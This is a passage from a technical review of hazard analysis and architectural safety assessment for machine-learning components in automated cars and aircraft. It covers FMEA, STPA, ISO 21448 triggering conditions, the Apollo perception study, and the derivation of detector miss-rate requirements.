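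In FMEA, engineers examine every part, so they are less likely to forget one. But they consider only one cause at a time. For example, a detector may find people at dusk and people in dark coats, yet miss a person in a dark coat at dusk. They also look only for failures, and a learned component can contribute to a hazard without failing.

### Guidewords

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of five or six people goes through a design and asks how it could deviate from its specification. The team uses guidewords, a fixed list of ways in which an output can be wrong, so that it doesn't stop at the obvious deviations. Feiler and colleagues apply guidewords to the connections between parts, where the main ones are omission, commission (an output that should not be there), early, late and wrong value.

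In the detector's list of pedestrians, omission means a person is missing, and commission means the list includes someone who isn't there. An early entry could make the car brake for a person who is still on the pavement and about to stop.

The braking formula given earlier shows the effects of late reports and wrong values. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car 20 metres from a standing pedestrian has to brake at 6.1 m/s². If the detector reports the person half a second late, the car has to brake at 10.8 m/s², which is above the emergency braking limit of 10 m/s². If the detector reports a distance of 30 metres instead of 20, the controller will calculate that 3.7 m/s² is enough, and the car will hit the person unless later reports correct the distance.

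Feiler and colleagues divide wrong values into those the receiving component can detect and those it can't. A distance of minus 5 metres is obviously wrong, but a reading of 30 metres when the true distance is 20 looks normal. Learned components often produce wrong values that look normal, so a simple range check in the controller offers little protection. Feiler and colleagues also list more specific errors, such as a value that stays stuck or messages that arrive at an irregular rate.

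Guidewords suit learned components fairly well because they describe outputs, so analysts can use them without a theory of how the network works. For the same reason, they don't indicate which camera images lead to the wrong output.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen when a part breaks, but also when working parts together produce the wrong command. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

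Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Sharma and colleagues list three losses, which are collisions with mobile objects, collisions with immobile objects, and injuries to passengers without a collision. Their hazards include failing to keep a minimum distance from an object ahead and braking hard enough to hurt passengers.

The next step is to draw a diagram showing what each component controls and what feedback it receives. In the braking car, the controller commands the brakes, the brakes slow the car, and the camera and radar channels send the controller data about the new situation. Sharma and colleagues tried several levels of detail for their diagram and concluded that a generic one was best.

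Analysts then examine each command for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- the controller gives no brake command although a pedestrian is within braking distance;
- it gives an unsafe command, such as braking hard for nothing or with too little force;
- it gives the command too early or too late;
- it releases the brakes before the danger has passed, or holds them for too long.

Turning each entry round produces a safety requirement, for example that the controller shall command braking when a pedestrian is within braking distance.

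In the last step, analysts look for scenarios that explain each unsafe command. These scenarios depend heavily on the controller's process model, its internal picture of the car and the surroundings. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a spacecraft crash to show that an accident can happen without any part breaking. The spacecraft's legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a touchdown signal. The computer's process model then showed the craft on the ground, so the computer shut off the thruster in mid-air.

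In the braking car, the process model might show a clear road because the camera has failed, a message is late, or the detector, though working as trained, has missed a person half hidden by a van. The detector might also have found the person, but the controller predicted that she would stay on the pavement. Analysts also have to consider correct commands that the brakes do not carry out.

STPA thus lets analysts consider a learned component that works but isn't good enough, though it doesn't require them to. Sharma and colleagues used a fixed table to search for causes. For the sensors, controller, actuator and vehicle, they asked whether information could be missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed. The table lists spoofing, component failure, unmet electrical requirements and communication failure as the possible reasons. A detector trained on too few images of wheelchair users fits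 none of these. One of their entries does describe this kind of problem, an "image processing performance fault" that leads to a wrong prediction of an object's path, but the table's list of reasons would not have led them to it.

Finding scenarios is also the least structured part of the method. Sharma and colleagues wrote twelve scenarios, and the causes began to repeat after the first three. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly because new practitioners get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

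### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 is the car standard for functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading messages because the car brakes by itself. It adds the idea of a triggering condition, a circumstance in which an insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour. Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, presents this causal chain alongside the one used in failure analysis, where a fault causes an error, which leads to a failure and then a hazard.

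Suppose the braking car's detector has seen few training images of people against a low sun. That gap is an insufficiency and low sun is its triggering condition, and neither does harm without the other. Engineers can start from a known weakness and ask which conditions expose it, or go through the operating domain and ask how each condition affects the camera, the detector and the controller.

The number of combinations in such a search grows quickly. Six kinds of light, four kinds of weather, five kinds of clothing and eight postures give 960, without counting parked cars that hide part of the person. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to examine, and some triggering conditions will turn up only in tests or on the road.

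A hazardous output can be accurate. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, describe a lane-keeping system trained without examples of removed lane markings. At roadworks, it correctly locates the old markings, measures the distance to them accurately, and steers the car into the neighbouring lane. They therefore sort hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and by whether they fall within the performance that engineers expected from development.

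An accurate output can also be unexpected. In another of their examples, a drone has learned to avoid collisions by banking left, which works in some situations. When it meets another aircraft head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. The other pilot does so, but the drone banks left, and the two turn towards each other. An FMEA could easily overlook this because the drone did what its training rewarded.

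Smith and colleagues suggest using their categories alongside FMEA. In their view, developers will prevent many of the expected problems through better data and training, but will rely more on runtime detection and the architecture for the unexpected ones. This distinction helps engineers decide where to put protections, but it is less useful for finding hazards, since nobody can list unexpected outputs in advance.

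Zeller shows how to put faults and insufficiencies into one fault tree. Each part of the system gets its own small tree, and the trees are connected in the same way as the parts. The tree can contain "deficiencies", which each combine an insufficiency with its triggering condition. Zeller tried this on a small rover that measures distance with ultrasonic sensors and detects pedestrians with a neural network. The cut sets showed which combinations of faults and deficiencies lead to a collision or an unintended stop, and where a protection was missing. Zeller could not yet assign probabilities to the deficiencies, and found that some cases are clearer when the triggering condition and the insufficiency are separate entries.

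### What the methods find in practice

The methods overlap, but their blind spots for learned components differ.

| Method | Starting point | What it finds | What it tends to miss when a component is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and risk assessment | Behaviour of the car | Dangerous behaviours and how serious they are | Rare situations in which the component is especially weak |
| Fault tree | One hazard | Combinations of causes | The conditions behind "detector misses the pedestrian" |
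| FMEA | Each part | Effects of single failures | Combinations of conditions, and accurate outputs that cause harm |
| Guidewords | Each output | Missing, unwanted, mistimed and wrong outputs | The inputs that produce them |
| STPA | Losses and commands | Unsafe commands, including those given without any failure | Specific weaknesses of the component, unless analysts ask about them |
| Search for triggering conditions | Operating domain and known weaknesses | Conditions in which a healthy component is not good enough | Conditions nobody thought of, and patterns the model learned by accident |

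Few studies have compared how many hazards the methods find. Sulaman and colleagues had one analyst apply FMEA to their collision avoidance system and another apply STPA. The time spent did not differ much. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22, for a total of 30 distinct hazards. The researchers report that 13 were common to both, 9 came only from STPA and 8 only from FMEA. In their detailed mapping, however, two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so only 11 of the 22 STPA hazards have an FMEA counterpart.

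Only the STPA analyst listed unnecessary braking, and only the FMEA analyst listed an operating system that runs too slowly and an attacker who imitates a sensor. STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for communication errors. For object detection, both analysts named only defects, malfunctions, device failures and communication problems, and neither considered a detector that works as designed but still misses an obstacle.

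Sharma and colleagues repeat a claim from Leveson's work that STPA identifies all the causes that other techniques find. The eight hazards that only FMEA found are evidence against this claim, but each method had only one analyst, so the differences may reflect the analysts as much as the methods.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) reports on 21 students who applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. STPA covered a wider range of software safety requirements but took the inexperienced analysts longer. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports that an STPA analysis of a fully automated vehicle at the supplier Continental identified 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios.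 These figures give an idea of the workload, but they don't show that STPA found more than another method would have, because no second method was used for comparison.

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) assesses how well the four methods suit automatic emergency braking and discusses combining them. The robotaxi company Waymo (2020) also describes using several methods, including fault trees, FMEA and STPA. It values STPA for finding non-obvious interactions between parts, and has developed its own method for the software that decides how the car behaves.

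Specialists disagree about whether the older methods belong in this list. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* considers fault trees and FMEA unsuitable for AI-based systems because they target failures of individual parts. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend both for AI models, along with STPA and HAZOP. The objection is persuasive if engineers expect FMEA to discover how a network will go wrong, but weaker if they already know that the network fails to detect people and want to trace the consequences. On present evidence, an assessor should expect at least one method that starts from harm, one that examines every part, and a separate search for triggering conditions.

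### Components graded "quality managed"

Developers often use the QM grade to decide which parts need no safety analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that this is a mistake for AI components. Their example is a hands-off driving function that works only on motorways and leaves the driver responsible. A learned perception component helps decide whether the car is on a motorway. When the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, the component gets the location wrong, so the car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then calculates a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

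The fault assessment rates this event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The sum is 6, so the grade is QM, with the comment that the driver is responsible for switching the function on only where it is safe. Under ISO 21448, however, engineers have to estimate the remaining risk of the same event and compare it with an acceptable level, because severity and controllability are both above zero.

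A QM grade means that faults in the component need no special safety process. It does not indicate how often a fault-free component mistakes one road for another, so it cannot justify skipping the search for insufficiencies.

However, the example does not establish that the component is dangerous, because Abbaspour and colleagues give no measured error rate and assume "for the purposes of this discussion" that the remaining risk is too high. An optimistic rating could also be part of the problem. They argue that drivers may not know the conditions in which the function is safe, which suggests C3 instead of C2. The sum would then be 7 and the grade ASIL A. Even ASIL A would not deal with the misjudged location, because it mainly makes development stricter with regard to faults.

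Abbaspour and colleagues' rule for starting the second analysis covers almost any event that could injure someone and that drivers can't always control, however rare the situation. They also state the rule inconsistently, sometimes requiring both ratings to be above zero and sometimes only one. If one were enough, an event that was hard to control would qualify even if it couldn't injure anyone.

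The analysis produces sample requirements as well as a list of hazards. The component should be right at least 99% of the time and wrong no more than once in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the first condition permits 1,800 errors and the second permits one. The paper also mentions a possible target of one undesired event in a million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so the car would meet the target only if at most one error in 1,000 led to such an event.

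A reasonable policy is to include every AI component in the hazard search, whatever its grade, and to base the amount of further work on its estimated risk. In the pedestrian-braking car, the search would then include a learned rain sensor. Engineers might grade the sensor QM because the driver can see the rain, but if it misses a downpour, the braking system keeps running outside its operating domain.

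### Operating domains for AI systems in general

Hazard analysis is easier for cars because engineers can describe the roads, speeds and weather in which a car will operate. A general-purpose AI model may have no stated conditions of use. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that nobody can assess the risk of such a model as a whole because it has too many possible uses. The report calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

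To define that use, it proposes five headings:

- the application, such as transport, health or law;
- the people involved, from users to those whose data trained the model;
- the routes by which the system takes in data and affects the world, including sensors, training data and interfaces;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race;
- the assets at stake, such as data, equipment and money.

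Assessors have to consider every heading, even where they see no risk at first.

The headings prompt engineers to ask questions that a list of roads and weather would not. For the braking car, they would ask whether the detector finds children and wheelchair users as reliably as other people, and whether a detector trained on a faulty batch of data could reach every car through an update.

The wider headings do not all work as limits on operation, though. A car can measure its speed and switch a function off above 60 km/h, but it can't treat a child in the road as outside its domain. Engineers still need the conventional description, with conditions that the car can recognise. They can then use the wider headings to look for people and causes that this description leaves out. The proposal also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, which an assessor needs before setting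 a numerical target for a learned component.

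## Checking an existing design for structural flaws

Assessors often have to judge a system that someone else has already built. They can compare the design with the requirements from the hazard analysis to find those that no component can meet. This requires documents and source code but no test drives, and it can uncover flaws that better training would not fix.

### Recovering the architecture

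Design documents describe the system engineers planned, which may differ from the one they built. An assessor therefore draws one architecture diagram from the documents and another from the code, then investigates the differences.

In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, components exchange data by writing messages to named streams and reading messages from them. Listing the writers and readers of each stream gives an assessor most of the diagram. But the list does not show what a component does with a message. A controller may receive a "camera blocked" message and ignore it, so the assessor has to follow the important messages through the code.

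Learned components need care because much of their behaviour comes from the ordinary code around them. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied how Apollo's code and its learned models fit together in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*. The code around a pedestrian detector might discard every detection with a confidence below 0.5. If the network detected a person with a confidence of 0.45, the planner would never receive that detection, and an assessor who examined only the network would not notice.

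### Tracing requirements to parts

For each safety requirement, the assessor identifies the parts that should meet it and looks for a design decision that does so. The verdict is "met", "unmet" or "undecidable". For the car that brakes for pedestrians, some of the results might look like this:

| Requirement | What the assessor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The controller shall notice within 0.3 seconds that the detector has stopped sending | A timer that restarts with every message and raises an alarm after 0.3 seconds | Met |
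| The car shall warn the driver when dirt blocks the camera | No part that checks the image for dirt | Unmet |
| The controller shall remember a pedestrian for one second after the last detection | Code that replaces the whole list of pedestrians ten times a second | Unmet |
| The detector shall find people in dark clothes on unlit streets | A network and a description of its training images | Undecidable from the design |

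If the verdict is undecidable, the assessor should state what evidence would settle it, in this case a test with enough encounters at night. The verdict shouldn't change to "met" just because nobody has found a problem.

Sometimes a learned component meets a requirement in only part of the operating domain, for example by day but not at night. The guideline ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify such cases and report them to the team developing the surrounding system, according to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026). That team can then restrict the function to daylight or add a sensor that works in the dark.

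### The Apollo study

Sangeeth Kochanthara and colleagues assessed in this way whether the design of Apollo 7.0's perception system was safe enough for a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. TU Eindhoven's *Improving the safety of next-generation software for self and connected driving* (2023) describes the study as part of Kochanthara's doctoral thesis. The researchers published working files showing their method as *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022).

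They first described the road and the conditions of use. They then carried out a hazard analysis and risk assessment to set safety goals for the whole vehicle, each with a risk level. They used fault trees to translate these into goals for individual components, from which they derived 58 safety requirements in two groups, one for traditional software and one for learned parts. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (2026) notes that they worked from both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

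One goal can lead to requirements in both groups. If the goal is that the car must not hit a slower vehicle ahead, a fault tree might trace a collision to a vehicle missing from the perception output, either because a sensor message was lost or because the network did not recognise the vehicle. Handling the lost message requires a time limit in traditional software, while handling the recognition failure requires placing a requirement on the network or on a part that can compensate for the network's failure.

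For each requirement, the researchers listed suitable design choices and searched the material on Apollo's perception system for matching decisions. They recorded where they had looked, their verdict and the reason for it. They judged that the design met 38 of the 58 requirements, including all those on traditional software. The 20 unmet requirements all concerned learned components and made up most of the requirements on those components.

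"Met at design level" means the design contains a suitable provision. The code may still have a bug, or the provision may work badly in practice. The number of requirements met, 38 out of 58, also doesn't measure how safe the system is, because one unmet requirement with a high risk level can matter more than several others together.

Traditional software may have done better partly because its protections are easier to see. Engineers have long used timeouts and plausibility checks, which are easy to find in code. Evidence about a learned part may be in training data and test records that are not in a software repository. Some of the 20 shortfalls could therefore reflect missing evidence, although a manufacturer that wanted to use Apollo would have to supply that evidence or change the design. The verdicts apply to version 7.0 on one road and would need to be checked again for a newer version.

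*From Leaderboard to Deployment* also mentions an earlier study by Tabani and colleagues, who checked Apollo against the software guidelines in ISO 26262. This kind of check examines how programmers wrote the code, so it is of little use for finding protections missing from the design.

*From Leaderboard to Deployment* takes from the Apollo study that learned perception brings specific risks, which need targeted protection. Serban, in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, describes three ways to change a design for this purpose:

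- Other parts take over all responsibility for safety. They use their own sensors to delay or replace an unsafe manoeuvre that the learned component proposes.
- The system rejects outputs that it has reason to distrust. A drone at high altitude, for instance, can reject a report of a bird because its altimeter shows that it is flying too high to meet one.
- Engineers choose a less powerful algorithm whose safety properties they can verify.

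Serban considered verification almost impossible for complicated tasks. For highway perception, engineers therefore have only the other two changes, which both add something outside the network.

### Flaws that show in a diagram

Tracing requirements finds only the places where a design fails to cover a requirement that somebody thought to write down, so an assessor should also search the architecture for arrangements that are dangerous in almost any system.

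| Flaw | Sign in the diagram | In the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | Every path from the sensors to the brakes passes through one box, cable or power supply | Camera and radar depend on the same power supply |
| Monitor fed by the part it monitors | The monitor's only input comes from the monitored part | A distance check reads only the detector's list |
| Missing health signal | A part sends data but no status, or no other part reads the status | A dirty camera produces an empty list, as an empty street would |
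| Discarded history | Each new frame goes straight to the decision, with no stored data beside it | A person disappears from the plan after one missed frame |
| No path to a fallback | No arrow leads from fault detection to a simpler behaviour, or that behaviour needs the failed part | Stopping in the lane requires lane positions from the failed camera |

A diagram of functions may not show a single point of failure. The documentation for version 2.5 of Apollo, now long out of date, describes one network that outputs both lane lines and objects. It says that separate networks usually perform better but would cost more and take more processing time. A diagram of functions could show lane detection and object detection as two boxes, although a fault in the shared network could disable both. The assessor therefore needs a second diagram showing which network, processor and power supply each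 function uses.

A monitor without its own source of data repeats the errors of the component it monitors. If the detector misses a pedestrian, a distance check that uses the detector's list of objects will report that the road is clear. Connecting the check to the radar removes this structural flaw but does not guarantee that the monitor works well enough.

HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) recommends that developers write a "Minimum Equipment List" of the subsystems that must be free of faults in each operating mode. An assessor can use this list to find missing health signals by checking whether each subsystem has a signal that would reveal its failure. For example, if the braking car's night mode needs headlights but no signal reports a broken one, the car will stay in that mode with too little light for its camera.

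An assessor can also use the lists to check a system's fallbacks. HORIBA MIRA expects a system to have several, so that it can continue in a degraded mode after a fault or in bad weather. The assessor can remove one subsystem at a time and check whether the remaining ones still satisfy the list for some mode. If they don't, the designers have not planned what the car should do after that failure.

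*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) shows how discarding past detections can lead to a collision. In one simulated test, the driving system Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that took the person into account. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. When it detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid a collision. At ten frames a second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres during five missed frames. A design that kept the pedestrian's last position and speed could have continued to plan around the person during that time.

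Other failures in these tests had several causes. In four cases the car did not reach its destination, and in one of them it hit the pavement. Apollo detected the pedestrian only at close range, after it had chosen its path. It slowed down in time but then followed the pedestrian while trying to keep to that path, when it should have waited for the person to pass. An assessor who examined only the detector would have found the late detection but missed the planner's response to it.

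### Modelling how errors spread

Large systems have too many connections for an assessor to follow by eye. The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) lets engineers describe software, hardware and connections in a form that a computer can analyse. With an extension called the error annex, engineers declare which errors each part can start, which it passes on, possibly in a changed form, and which it stops. *Architecture Fault Modeling and Analysis with the Error Model Annex, Version 2*, a guide from the Software Engineering Institute (2016), explains that they can also state which parts should detect, report and manage each error.

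A small model of the braking car's camera channel could contain these declarations:

| Part | Starts | Passes on | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | No image; blurred image | – | – |
| Detector | List with a person missing | No image becomes no list; blurred image becomes a list with a person missing | – |
| Controller | No brake command | List with a person missing becomes no brake command, if the radar also misses the person | No list for 0.3 seconds: raises an alarm and relies on the radar |

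If the camera cable breaks, the detector sends no list, and the controller detects this within 0.3 seconds. A dirty lens is more dangerous in this design because the detector still sends a correctly formatted list on time, but the list omits the pedestrian. The controller cannot distinguish this list from one that describes an empty street, so the error reaches the brakes unless the radar detects the pedestrian.

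The result depends on how engineers classify the error. If they entered a missed pedestrian as "no data", the model would wrongly indicate that the controller's timer catches it.

A computer can also compare the two ends of each connection. If the detector can send its list late but the controller's description mentions only missing and wrong data, nobody has planned for a late list.

Feiler and colleagues model the aircraft engine controller mentioned earlier in this way, with missing, bad and late data as the basic errors on each connection. They also consider the data bus (a shared cable for messages), which carries both the commands to the engine and the speed readings from it, so a total bus failure removes both. The model also shows that the cockpit and the autopilot could receive different speed readings from one engine, which leads to a new safety requirement.

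Their more detailed design has two channels for controlling fuel flow, each with its own processor and data bus. One process selects the input for both channels, and another chooses between their outputs. Both processes run on a third processor, which is therefore a single point of failure for the two channels. This processor is also connected to both buses. In the model, a short circuit on a bus makes the channel's processor fail. If the shared processor also fails when a bus short-circuits, a fault on either bus will disable both channels. Feiler and colleagues intend the design only as an illustration, but it shows why a diagram with two parallel channels is not enough to establish redundancy.

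In the error annex, engineers declare by hand how errors pass through each part. *Safety Annex for the Architecture Analysis and Design Language* describes an alternative in which they model each part's normal behaviour and its possible failures. A model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states, then works out how errors spread. This saves work and avoids forgotten paths, but it needs a description of how each part behaves. Nobody can write a description of a pedestrian detector's behaviour that covers every image, so engineers would still have to declare its errors by hand.

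Simulation can supply some of the missing information. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) injects errors into the AI parts of a simulated vehicle and uses the results to estimate how errors spread between those parts. Its model predicted reliability more accurately than the models it was compared with. An assessor could use such results to check whether the declared error paths are complete, but only for the kinds of error injected.

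### What remains to check in an end-to-end system

In an end-to-end system, an assessor can still examine the sensors, power supplies, message timing and connection to the brakes. The assessor can also inspect the fallback, including whether it works without the model. But the single learned model has no separate parts to which the assessor could trace a requirement.

Serban concludes that fault detection in such a system is limited to checking whether the model is online. A model that steers towards a barrier with high confidence would pass this check. Serban also finds that specification errors are harder to reason about in such a system, because engineers make fewer explicit design decisions.

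An autonomous system may be required to remember a pedestrian for one second after the last detection. In a staged system, with separate perception and planning, an assessor can check this by reading the code that stores pedestrians. The design of an end-to-end system doesn't show whether it meets the requirement, so the assessor needs a closed-loop test that hides a pedestrian for several frames. Passing such a test is evidence for the situations tested, while the code in the staged system applies to every pedestrian the detector reports, but not to those it misses.

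Some end-to-end models also output a list of objects. This list can serve as the missing interface only if the model calculates its plan from it, which the assessor has to check. If the plan and the list are separate outputs, the list can be correct even when the plan doesn't account for a pedestrian on it.

### End-to-end, staged or both

The case for end-to-end design starts with the fact that interfaces chosen by engineers can leave out useful information. A staged system might describe a pedestrian only by her position and speed, so the planner would not receive the information that she glanced over her shoulder before stepping into the road. An end-to-end model could learn to use that information. Serban is concerned about safety but acknowledges that end-to-end learning works well enough to replace large amounts of conventional software.

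In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue for dividing a system into explicit stages, mainly because safety requirements concern objects, distances and times, and an assessor needs a place in the system where these quantities appear. They accept that information may be lost at each boundary between stages.

They also want interfaces to carry more information than current object lists usually do. A detector should report the evidence for a pedestrian, how uncertain it is, how long the result stays valid and in which conditions it is reliable. If it cannot meet these conditions, it should report "unknown" or a degraded status. In the braking car, this would let the controller tell a dirty camera from an empty street. However, a learned detector's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be wrong.

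BMW's engineers protect the driving function with a separate system, the three-channel emergency brake described at the start. An assessor can examine the brake even if the driving function is hard to analyse, so engineers could in principle use the same arrangement with an end-to-end model. The hand-written speed rule in *Lao Siji* gave a learned model similar protection.

Serban doubted that learned systems could have truly different backups, because only neural networks recognise objects well enough and they share weaknesses. This objection applies to a second network that does the same job, but it is weaker against a radar channel that only has to detect something solid ahead, without recognising it.

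A parallel channel protects only against the hazards engineers designed it to handle. Emergency braking does not stop a car from steering into the next lane, so that hazard needs its own protection or the driving model must still handle it. The two channels will also sometimes disagree. Selva Kumar (2024) examines comparing the channels to detect hazardous situations, but such comparisons produce both false alarms and misses.

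A staged design or a parallel channel gives an assessor more to check, but it does not prove that the car drives more safely. An end-to-end system could have fewer crashes even if an assessor cannot tell from its design whether it meets most of its requirements. Its developer then needs more evidence from tests and operation. The assessor's most useful structural finding is which hazards have protection outside the model, because the assessor must rely entirely on that evidence for the others.

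Standards bodies have started to address end-to-end systems directly. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a Chinese committee published two drafts on 10 November 2026, one on developing end-to-end models and one on testing driving systems that use them. Both are proposals for voluntary guidance.

### Foundation models as planners

Foundation models, such as language models and models that combine images with text, are large models trained on broad collections of data. Some also output actions, so developers can use them to plan or even to control a vehicle. Zheng and colleagues want them to assist with planning without directly controlling the vehicle. Other parts of the system should check the models' proposals wherever engineers can define what a correct proposal is.

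For example, a foundation model may suggest passing a parked van by using the oncoming lane. To make this checkable, the system has to turn the suggestion into a plan with explicit assumptions. Suppose the manoeuvre takes 5 seconds at 8 m/s and an oncoming car may approach at 14 m/s. The lane must then be clear for at least

5 × (8 + 14) = 110 metres

If a detector is specified as reliable only up to 80 metres, an empty list of detected objects does not justify a manoeuvre that needs a clear road beyond that distance. A conventional checker can compare the two distances and reject the plan, regardless of how the model produced it. An assessor can verify from the design that the checker makes this comparison.

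The checker still needs trustworthy data. In the architecture of Zheng and colleagues, foundation models can also help to build the world model, an explicit description of the objects around the vehicle and how they relate to one another. If the world model leaves out a cyclist, the planner may propose a path through the cyclist's position, and a checker that uses the same world model will accept it. Because they share the world model, this is the same flaw as in a monitor that gets its data from the part it monitors. Zheng and colleagues warn against treating the world model as unquestionably true and propose passing its uncertainty on to later parts. That helps if the world model marks the cyclist's presence as uncertain. If it leaves out the cyclist and indicates no uncertainty, the checker needs data that bypasses the world model, such as a direct radar measurement.

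A design may include a monitor and a verified safe controller that can take over from a learned one during operation. An assessor should trace the inputs of both the monitor and the safe controller back to the sensors. If both controllers rely on a foundation model's description of the road, the safe controller may take over and steer into the same cyclist the learned one would have hit.

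## Turning a system safety target into a requirement on the learned component

An assessor cannot test a requirement such as "the detector shall find people in dark clothes" until someone states how often the detector may fail. Engineers derive that number from the harm a failure could cause. Pai shows how to do this for the aircraft system mentioned earlier, which uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs during taxiing and warns the crew when the aircraft approaches a prohibited area. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) analysed the system first, and Pai corrects parts of that analysis.

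### From the hazard to the detector's share

The crew already watches for signs, and the system only adds a warning in case they are distracted. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore rated a malfunction of the warning as "minor", the aviation category for a slight loss of safety margin or a slight increase in workload. US guidance for small aircraft allows a minor failure once per 1,000 flight hours on average (10⁻³ per flight hour).

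The rating depends on what the aircraft does with the detector's output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes several variants of a similar system. Failures have minor effects when the system only assists the pilot, but a variant that feeds an autonomous controller may need DAL B or even DAL A, the strictest level. Pai's system can also brake by itself, but the derivation covers only the warning, so the derived numbers do not apply to automatic braking.

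The top event in the fault tree is a malfunction of the warning. It occurs if the cockpit warning system malfunctions, other hardware fails, or the sign detector gives the brake controller a wrong result. The tree leaves out errors in conventional software, as is usual in aviation. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing warning as a loss of the system, but Pai points out that a warning can also be missing when every part is running, because the network has not recognised the sign.

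An average flight lasts four hours, so the target allows 4 × 10⁻³ malfunctions per flight. The analysis allots a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴, to missed signs. Engineers have to choose how to divide the target, but they can use the tree to check that the shares don't exceed it in total. Since a flight passes two No Entry signs on average, Pai halves the share to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or 1 in 5,000.

Pai gives this last figure "per flight" in one place and "per taxi operation" in others. The halving makes sense only if the figure applies to each sign, because two signs at 2 × 10⁻⁴ add up to the detector's share for the flight. "Per taxi operation" means the same if the aircraft passes one sign while taxiing out and one while taxiing in. If it passed five signs each way, the ten signs would add up to five times that share.

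Writing requirements in a formal language can expose such ambiguities. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes a tool that turns restricted English into logical formulas. The tool could express all 21 requirements for an industrial aircraft perception system, 19 of which were probabilistic. Checking that the formulas matched what the engineers meant took about 30 hours of discussion over several months.

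Car engineers must also consider how often an error matters. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) derives a permissible perception error rate from a target for the whole vehicle, using the share of driving time in which the situation is potentially dangerous. That share is about 20% with the paper's figures for three speed ranges, so most misses are harmless. This allows a higher error rate, but only if the detector is no more likely to miss in dangerous situations than in safe ones.

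### From the share to a miss rate per image

The system has to recognise a sign early enough for the pilot to stop. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². The detector must work from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. At about ten images a second, the network checks 12 images in that time.

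The component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images the network misses. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. The highest tolerable miss rate is about 0.124, where the total reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

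The highest tolerable miss rate depends strongly on the confirmation rule. It would be about 0.083 if the rule required seven detections and about 0.17 if it required five. The safety target has much less influence. A target 100 times stricter would lower the tolerable rate only from 0.124 to about 0.06, because the probability of seven independent misses in twelve images falls quickly as p falls. This large gain in safety from a small improvement in p depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent.

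One of Pai's other requirements is hard to reconcile with the rule. It limits the proportion of missed images per sign to 0.187 (the average plus one standard deviation), or just over 2 images out of 12. A network with the permitted miss rate of 0.1 would break this requirement on about 11% of signs by missing three or more images, even if its misses were independent. Yet the component still confirms a sign after six misses. The limit could serve as a warning level in tests, but not as a condition that every sign must meet.

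### How many test images the requirement needs

A measured miss rate of 0.1 does not prove that the true rate is 0.1, because the test images are only a sample. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that a sample average differs from the true average by more than a tolerance ε. To keep this chance below δ, a test needs at least

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

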